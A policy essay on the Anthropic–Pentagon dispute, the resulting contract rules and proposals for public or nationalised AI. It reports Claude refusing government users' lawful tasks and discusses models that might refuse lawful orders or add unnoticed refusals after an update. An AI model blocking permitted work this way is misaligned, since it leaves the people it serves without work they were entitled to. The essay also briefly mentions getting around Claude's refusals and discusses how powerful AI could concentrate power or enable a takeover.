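The D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), rests on the risk that Claude would fail to do what the military needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure what it could rely on. In his view, the Pentagon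 excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the supply-risk designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. A supplier with no hostile intent is plainly not an adversary, but it is a person, so section 4713 could cover its conduct even though section 3252 does not. Both courts also had to decide why the Pentagon acted, and they interpreted much the same events differently.

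Lin is more convincing about the motive. A ban on unrelated business doesn't make the Pentagon's software safer, and it makes sense mainly as a punishment. Her account also weakens some of the evidence that Claude had failed government users. In the 2025 incident that government lawyers cited repeatedly, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get around Claude's refusals. The appeals court is more convincing about the technology. A developer that trains a model to follow its values may produce one that refuses a lawful order, and the buyer can't find every such case by testing.

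On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when the record of Congress's debates suggests that lawmakers had other threats in mind. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also backed a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

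The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban.

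### The case for each side

Hegseth argued mainly that no supplier should hold a veto over the armed forces. Voters can remove a president, Congress can defund a programme and courts can stop an illegal one, but none of them chose Amodei. The problem is practical as well as constitutional. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones might have less than a minute. Even if nobody ever made that call, commanders would have to plan for a possible refusal.

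The argument is strongest when a company has no substitute. Anthropic had no substitute on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026, so its usage policy in effect applied to everyone who needed a frontier model for classified work.

Anthropic's case starts with every business's freedom to turn down work. A developer also knows better than its customers where its model fails. Conditions on military goods are not unusual either, since the American government itself restricts what allies may do with the weapons it sells them.

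Anthropic can also point out that a "lawful use" standard rules out little. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restraint is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The defence secretary can rewrite it, and the White House told him in section 3(a) of NSPM-11 to do so within 90 days. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore agrees to terms that its customer can partly rewrite. On surveillance, agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such records into profiles of nearly everyone.

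The two positions are partly compatible. Officials can decide what the military does, companies can decide what they sell, and if they disagree they can stop working together. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The legal dispute was about whether the government could also punish the company for refusing.

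Parting ways works less well when it takes months, because the supplier's limits bind the military in the meantime. It would fail if every frontier developer refused the same work, since a handful of executives would then be setting defence policy. Having several suppliers solves the problem of delay, but not the problem of them all refusing. Congress could deal with that by deciding for itself which uses of AI are acceptable, which would also answer Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date.

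### What the other developers accepted

xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline, and did not announce any limits of its own.

OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. It agreed to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its contract addressed those objections largely by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also planned to run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. A few days later, after criticism, it added a term prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

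In a memo written during an angry week and leaked to the press, Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". That is too harsh on one point, because filters on a cloud service can stop a request and Anthropic's terms could not. But a clause that forbids only what law and policy already forbid gives little protection if officials change the policy.

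Google followed in April, reportedly agreeing to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. The statement of intent may therefore carry moral weight but would be hard to enforce.

All three kept their government business, and two got wording close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. The Pentagon seems to have cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them in a disputed case.

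### Employees

In 2018 Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google should not be in "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Project Maven carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

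During the dispute in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. In April, around 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, but the company went ahead with it. A separate group of 38 people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the risks of AI.

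None of this employee opposition stopped a contract. Google had less to lose when it walked away from Project Maven in 2018, because the contract was small and leaving brought no penalty. By 2026 it had seen a competitor lose all its federal business in an afternoon. Employees may still have influenced the wording of contracts, since OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms while its own staff were among the critics.

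### NSPM-11 and the civilian contract clause

The White House responded to the dispute with two provisions in NSPM-11, neither of which mentions Anthropic. In section 2(c) it told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can do any of three things to an AI system that the military or intelligence agencies depend on:

- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
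- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The provision concerns what a company is able to do, so on a narrow reading it doesn't affect a usage policy like Anthropic's, which the company had no means of enforcing. It is a bigger problem for OpenAI's approach, because a filter that blocks a request does prevent use. It is also unclear whether "knowledge and approval" applies only to modifications. If it does, an agency couldn't accept a supplier's off switch even if both sides wanted one. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes the more lenient view that a company can disable a system if the government approves first.

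Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The rule extends to subcontractors. A single refusal shouldn't be enough to end a contract, but section 2 also calls for making the best models broadly available "without delay", and an official could argue that a company which keeps insisting on limits is obstructing that policy. Crowell & Moring expect agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, which would give suppliers clearer rules to follow.

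Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing intelligence about threats or urgent operations. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The exceptions let an agency keep a model it can't replace, even if the administration has fallen out with its developer.

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), which published a draft contract clause on AI in March 2026, a week after the president's order against Anthropic. The draft would give the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and bar the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A company that resells another developer's model would also be responsible for that developer's compliance.

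The draft goes further than the Pentagon's wording because it covers how the model behaves as well as what the contract allows. Commercial models refuse many requests under their developers' policies, including requests for help making nerve agents. A health agency preparing for a chemical attack might have a lawful reason to ask for that help. Read literally, the draft would make developers build a separate government version without such refusals, as Anthropic partly did with Claude Gov. A large developer could do this, but it would be expensive for a small one. Each extra copy with fewer safeguards also adds to the risk that one is stolen.

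### A safety update in the middle of a war

Suppose that during a war, Air Force planners are using a model to work out which electrical substations power an enemy's radars. The developer then discovers that criminals are using the public version to plan attacks on power grids, and it trains the model to refuse questions that could help with such attacks.

If the planners have their own copy on a classified network, nothing changes at first. A Claude model doesn't change after installation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic can only supply a new model to replace it, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before anyone relies on it. The risk is that officials install the new model because it is better at other things and don't notice the new refusals. If it refuses one in 200 of the planners' requests, a test of 300 typical requests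 has a 22% chance of finding no refusals (0.995^300). With 1,000 requests, the chance falls below 1%. It would be easier still if the developer told testers what it had changed, so they could try those subjects first.

If the planners use the model through a service the developer runs, the change could take effect overnight. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 is meant to prevent this, and a contract can do so by fixing the model version and requiring notice of any change. A developer that forgot to ask first faces a serious legal risk. One update is not a "pattern of conduct" under section 3(b), but section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. After the September ruling, officials might try to apply that section to a developer's good-faith change.

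Suppose instead that the update fixes a fault that makes the model misread one map coordinate in 500. If the contract only restrained the developer, planners waiting for approval would be left with a model that could send a missile to the wrong building. The contract should also require the developer to report dangerous faults immediately and the military to decide within a day or so whether to install the fix, keeping the old version available in case the new one fails. Commanders would then decide which model to use, knowing what the developer knows about it.

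This arrangement would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic. No contract clause can make an unwilling developer supply next year's model.

### What the dispute cost

The Pentagon lost time when it stopped using Claude, but probably not much general capability. Moving the classified work to other models took about seven months, a little longer than the 180 days the department had allowed. The replacements were strong. In CAISI's tests in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above Claude Opus 4.6. The department also ended up with more suppliers, though it could have signed them up without expelling Anthropic.

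The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built a nuclear safety classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders and told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's models. The State Department, the Treasury and others cut off access to the models within days. Lin's order of 26 March blocked the government from carrying out these measures but did not require agencies to buy from Anthropic again.

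Hacking is the clearest example of a capability that officials did not want to lose. Weeks after the designation, the NSA and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the dispute affected any mission, so its full effect is unknown.

Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic's evidence in a lawsuit where it needed to show harm. The company was still spending heavily on compute in the third quarter, which suggests the designation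 did not cripple it.

Some contractors may avoid Anthropic more than the law requires, because a company with a billion-dollar military business has little reason to risk it over which chatbot it uses. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even to write military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the September ruling on the other statute, lawyers at Blank Rome used Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

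Eight companies signed up two months after the designation, so the dispute does not seem to have deterred other large developers from selling to the Pentagon, though it may have deterred them from arguing with it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors will be more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, so its view is predictable, but contractors do face this uncertainty.

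That kind of deterrence could hurt the military as well as the companies. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its federal contracts may hesitate to tell a general that its model isn't reliable enough for a weapon.

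## Public AI, a single national project and nationalisation

A government that owned a frontier model would not have to negotiate with a company like Anthropic over how to use it. People have proposed three ways for a government to own one. With public AI, the government builds and runs its own models and computers alongside private industry. In a single national project, the country's frontier work moves into one programme under government direction. With nationalisation, the government takes over existing companies.

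| | Who owns the models | Who directs the work | What happens to private labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI | The government | A public agency | They continue, as competitors and suppliers |
| Single national project | The government, the companies or a joint body | The government, through one chain of command | Their frontier work merges, though they may still sell products |
| Nationalisation | The government | The government | The state absorbs some or all of them |

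The proposals can overlap, but a national project could leave the companies' shareholders in place, and a state could nationalise one developer without merging it with the others.

### Public AI

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, base their case for public AI on national security (*The National Security Case for Public AI*, 2024). They want the government to build data centres, train models in them, prepare public data for training and hire people who can do this work. They would also regulate private AI companies like utilities, for example by separating cloud companies from model developers.

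They worry most about dependence. Elon Musk withheld Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. A government with its own engineers would also be a better customer, because it could tell a good bid from a bad one and do the job itself if every bid was poor. If a model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, they would rather public employees in a classified building encountered it first than company engineers under pressure to release it.

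Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who moved from government work to the AI industry, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the plan fails because the government could not recruit and keep leading specialists. He thinks it would have to pay them more than the president earns, and that many would still leave because of the bureaucracy. He considers the Energy Department's laboratories the nearest thing to a national AI infrastructure, and they already rely on contractors and hardware companies. A budget standoff in Congress could also leave a data centre full of expensive chips idle for weeks. He would rather the government built trust with companies than trained its own frontier models in parallel, which he thinks would be too expensive even for a government.

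Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political disagreement. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits in February 2026 comes fairly close, although the government ended the relationship. The episode supports Sitaraman and Pascal's worry about dependence, but it doesn't show that a public model would have been good enough to replace Claude.

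A rough calculation suggests how far behind a public model might be. Suppose the government built a secure centre with 50,000 H100-class chips, for about $1.75 billion in hardware. If the chips achieved 40% of their nominal speed, repeating a training run the size of Grok 4's would take:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months

Newer training methods would make the public model better than Grok 4, released in July 2025, but private developers would have the same methods and many more chips. The government would also need computing power for experiments before the final run.

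Switzerland has already tried something like this on a smaller scale. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights, along with its training data and code. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 30% of what GPT-4 needed two and a half years earlier. Apertus is useful for researchers inspecting every stage of a model's construction, but it did not come near the frontier.

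Other governments' "public AI" programmes are often less public than that term suggests. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, and sorts nine governments' programmes into four approaches. The government itself creates and runs the AI in only one of these approaches. The quickest approach is to contract the work out, which brings back the dependence that Sitaraman wants to escape.

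Public AI looks practical as a fallback. An agency with a few hundred engineers and its own chips could run open-weight models, test commercial ones and keep essential work going if a supplier left. It would need far more money and people to compete with frontier companies.

### A single national project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes how he expected it to happen:

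1. AI systems start to automate software engineering and other office work, and a frightening demonstration, such as help with a bioweapon, persuades officials that the technology is decisive in war.
2. The leading developers "voluntarily" merge their efforts. They might keep their private owners and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.
3. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.
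4. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site and build superintelligence there.

Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also thought the alternatives were worse. He argued that a start-up can't defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a chief executive with sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. A national project with a clear lead could also pause when safety tests gave worrying results, while competing companies might not dare to.

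By December 2026 the White House had a task force on AI, a voluntary testing process and commercial models on its classified networks. The developers were still competing and had not merged, and Congress had made no trillion-dollar appropriation. Aschenbrenner's forecast may still come true, since its deadline has not passed, but most of what the government has done so far is consistent with its being a demanding customer in an ordinary market.

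The argument from espionage is hard to assess because neither side gives evidence that an outsider could check. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, while Lockwood says the companies protect their training sites at least as well as the government protects classified data centres. If the companies' security is poor, the government could help to improve it without running their research. The White House has ordered agencies to give this kind of help.

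A newer proposal would have the government coordinate much more loosely. Benson Pham, a 2026 graduate of San Diego State University, argues in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* that the Genesis Mission gives scientists a platform but does little to mobilise industry. Pham wants a National AGI Consortium in which companies hold a majority of board seats. It would speed up power and grid connections, fund safety research that no company would pay for alone, and keep federal contracts competitive. Companies would match the government's funding. The consortium could not develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

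Pham's consortium is closer to a partnership than to Aschenbrenner's project, because the companies would keep competing to build AGI. The proposal relies heavily on the example of SEMATECH, which Pham credits with the recovery of American chipmaking, although economists who studied SEMATECH could not establish that it caused the recovery. Two of Pham's political aims also conflict. Pham wants Congress to be able to close the consortium when it has done its job, but also wants to protect it by spreading its benefits across enough districts, and members of Congress rarely vote to close something that employs their constituents.

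### Concentrated power and lost competition

Merging the leading developers would remove the substitutes the Pentagon relied on in 2026. The Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months because OpenAI, Google and others had built their own models. If a single project chose a poor technique or suffered a long outage, there might be nothing comparable to switch to.

A merger could still make development safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI competition, disaster is less likely when there are fewer teams. If four American developers and one Chinese developer compete, with an enmity of 0.5 between the teams and no knowledge of one another's progress, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the Americans merge, leaving two teams, and enmity doubles to 1, the chance falls to 50%. If the two teams also know each other's progress, it rises to 67%. A merger therefore helps only if it doesn't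 make the rivalry much worse, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a national project.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is more worried about the government than about the companies. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he warns that the government with the most powerful AI may become "the bad guy itself", and cites the Vietnam War as an example of what the United States can do when too little restrains it.

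Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries. But several of those checks depend on people. A president who wants to misuse an army needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, but with a capable and obedient AI might need only the few hundred people at the secure site. The danger also exists if a company controls the AI, so it is a reason to divide control and allow outside inspection, whoever owns the model. A secret project with one chain of command would make both difficult.

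### Nationalisation

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, propose nationalising the two companies if investors give up on them. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because a model is expensive to train and loses its value within months while Chinese competitors give similar ones away. Under their plan, the government would split each company in two, with national laboratories developing the models and regulated utilities running the data centres. The models would be open, and developers would stop duplicating one another's training runs.

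The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. In June there was talk of valuing OpenAI and Anthropic at a trillion dollars each, and buying both at that price would cost more than the federal deficit for 2025. If the government waited until after a collapse, it might get them for a small fraction of that.

A government that nationalised the AI companies would still have to pay to run them. At its latest rate, Anthropic alone spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, about a fifth of the $200 billion federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite. User fees could cover part of the cost, and a public laboratory might reduce it by choosing to train fewer models.

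Pay is a bigger problem. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil service salaries and let those who are dissatisfied leave. But they also say a model is out of date within months. That makes the staff more valuable than the weights, and the government could end up owning an outdated model without the people who know how to build the next one. A crash would lower private salaries too, which might persuade more researchers to stay, but Google and Meta have other profitable businesses and would probably still be hiring.

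TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises Cowen's case against nationalisation. He argues that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, that governments have a poor record with advanced software, and that bureaucratic procurement would ruin the companies making the progress. The example of China is the most persuasive part, because Chinese leaders could take over a laboratory far more easily than American leaders could and have mostly chosen not to. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that a seized company could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing.

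Others want nationalisation whether or not the companies fail. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* (2026). These arguments concern who should hold the power, so evidence about efficiency can't fully answer them. But they depend on the government being a safer owner than a company, and OpenAI and Anthropic can at least be sued, regulated and replaced by a competitor.

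A US president could not legally nationalise AI laboratories alone. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that he had no power to do so without Congress. The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government requisition property, so Congress would have to pass a new law. It would also have to decide how to separate the AI laboratories at Google and Meta from the search engine and social networks that fund them.

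### Shares and gradual control

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

A minority stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits without necessarily giving officials any control. It would also give the government a financial reason to favour a company it part-owns when testing models and awarding contracts. The Cato Institute warns that officials could easily back the wrong company at this early stage, as they might have backed MySpace or Yahoo in the early years of the internet. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government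 Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that state co-ownership would end open competition. That claim seems too strong for small, passive stakes spread evenly across the industry, but a large stake in one developer could well have that effect.

The Cairo Review expects American officials to gain control by gradual steps, or "soft nationalisation", and to leave ownership alone:

- Visibility: developers report large training runs, let officials test models and disclose security incidents.
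- Conditional permission: officials influence who may use a risky model and when the developer can release it.
- Operational integration: companies develop models on classified systems, depend on government contracts and give agencies priority in a crisis.

Formal seizure would come only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The Cairo Review suggests four possible triggers: a plainly dangerous model, a major training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on a company's models, and a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

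The United States already has some of each kind of control. Developers submit models for testing, the June executive order gives officials a say in which partners get early access, and eight companies have agreements covering classified networks. The government's temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 went further, because Anthropic considered the model ready for the public. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the problem, so a company that hosts a model may also influence whether people can use it.

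"Nationalisation" is a misleading word for much of this. Drug companies must prove that their products are safe, but nobody says that the state has nationalised them. Still, state control can grow without anyone deciding on it, and that is the useful part of the idea. Officials can tighten testing, contracts and security rules one at a time, often in secret, whereas buying a company requires a law, a price and a public debate. A company that depends on government business may also find it hard to object.

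### Three crash programmes

Supporters of a larger government role often point to three earlier programmes. In this table, the 2026 values are rough adjustments for inflation.

| | Manhattan Project | Office of Scientific Research and Development | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main years | 1942–46 | 1941–45 | 2020–21 |
| Cost at the time | About $2 billion | More than $500 million | About $18 billion |
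| Cost in 2026 dollars | About $37 billion | About $10 billion | About $23 billion |
| Staff | About 125,000 at its peak | A small headquarters, and nearly 4,000 people at its main radar laboratory | About 90 leaders in July 2020, with most of the work done by companies |
| Result | Atomic bombs in three years | Better radar, the proximity fuze and large-scale penicillin production | Two authorised vaccines in seven months |

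The Manhattan Project began slowly. In 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money. The Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Even this project relied on companies and a university. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

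The Manhattan Project resembles frontier AI in its urgency, its enormous industrial plants and the small number of people who understood the science. The comparison fails because private investors already fund frontier AI. In 1942 no private capital was invested in atomic bombs and only the government wanted to buy one, so the Army could create the industry from nothing. Anthropic alone now spends as much on compute and infrastructure in a year as the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's dollars. A determined government could still outspend Anthropic, since the project took about 0.4% of national output at its peak, which would now be around $125 billion a year. But the government would have to compete with investors or buy them out.

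The project also weakens the argument that a government programme would keep its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

After the war, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop blames the commission for putting weapons ahead of electricity, and suggests that power might otherwise have become almost free. The claim about almost free power is hard to believe, but Congress did let private companies own reactors from 1954, partly to speed up civilian nuclear development.

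**The Office of Scientific Research and Development**, directed by Vannevar Bush, mostly left scientists in their own institutions and signed more than 2,200 contracts with universities and companies. Contractors could often keep their patents, while the government got a free licence. The office also paid for early atomic research before the Army took it over.

The best evidence of lasting benefits comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War. *America, Jump-Started* (2023), by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, compares places and technologies that received more of the office's money with those that received less. The better-funded clusters produced more patents after the war, and more high-technology businesses and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The economists also found that American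 invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the office had funded. The office sent money to places that were already strong, which makes the effect of its funding harder to isolate, but the economists took earlier patenting into account.

A similar programme would probably change frontier AI less. Before the war the federal government spent very little on research, so the office's money transformed laboratories that had never had such budgets. Today's leading developers already have more money than the office had. A programme on Bush's model might do much more for universities, which lack such funds. The office was also a partnership, so its success doesn't support replacing private developers with a state project.

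**Operation Warp Speed** is closest to frontier AI in that private companies already owned the technology. From May 2020 the government paid several vaccine makers to run trials and build factories at the same time, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer took no government money for development but had a $1.95 billion government order that depended on success. Regulators authorised its vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Manufacturing took longer; officials had hoped for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

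Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposes copying Operation Warp Speed in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). The government would set a target, such as an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, then fund several attempts and help with compute and security. Laye was certain that this would succeed within a year. Laye also reports that forecasters and policy experts at a workshop doubted that the government could directly manage a large AGI project, because the talent was scattered and companies already led the field.

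Operation Warp Speed mainly protected companies from the financial risk of building factories for vaccines that might prove unusable. Frontier AI developers have less need for that protection, because they have millions of paying customers and investors willing to take such risks. A trial can also show whether a vaccine reduces illness, whereas experts still disagree about what would count as AGI. The Warp Speed approach suits products that only a government needs, such as a model that can run on a submarine, and safety tools that no customer will pay for.

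None of the three programmes involved taking over a successful private industry. President Wilson's takeover of the railways in 1917 is a closer precedent, but it gave the government tracks and trains that would still be useful a year later. A government that took over an AI company could lose the company's most valuable assets, its researchers, if they resigned.

### South Korea's competition

Some governments back domestic private developers and let them keep their models. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to build large models that didn't depend on foreign ones. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government offered chips, data and help with recruitment, from a budget of about 530 billion won (around $380 million). It planned to review the teams roughly every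 six months and narrow them to two.

By January 2026, LG had a model with 236 billion weights and SK Telecom had one with 519 billion. That month the ministry kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the other two. Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, failed the independence test because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then reopened the contest to fill one of the empty places.

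The funding equalled only about three and a half days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. None of the Korean models reached the frontier, and a model could meet the 95% target and still be far behind on harder tests. But Korea got several large models of its own for much less than a single American developer spends, and the government could stop supporting a weak team without closing a public laboratory.

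Developers everywhere reuse published components, which is often the cheapest way to build a good model. By forbidding this, the ministry lost Naver, one of its strongest companies, but gained more confidence that a foreign supplier could not cut the country off. South Korea still buys its AI chips from Nvidia, however. Its government also doesn't own the winning models, so it could have the same argument with LG that the Pentagon had with Anthropic.
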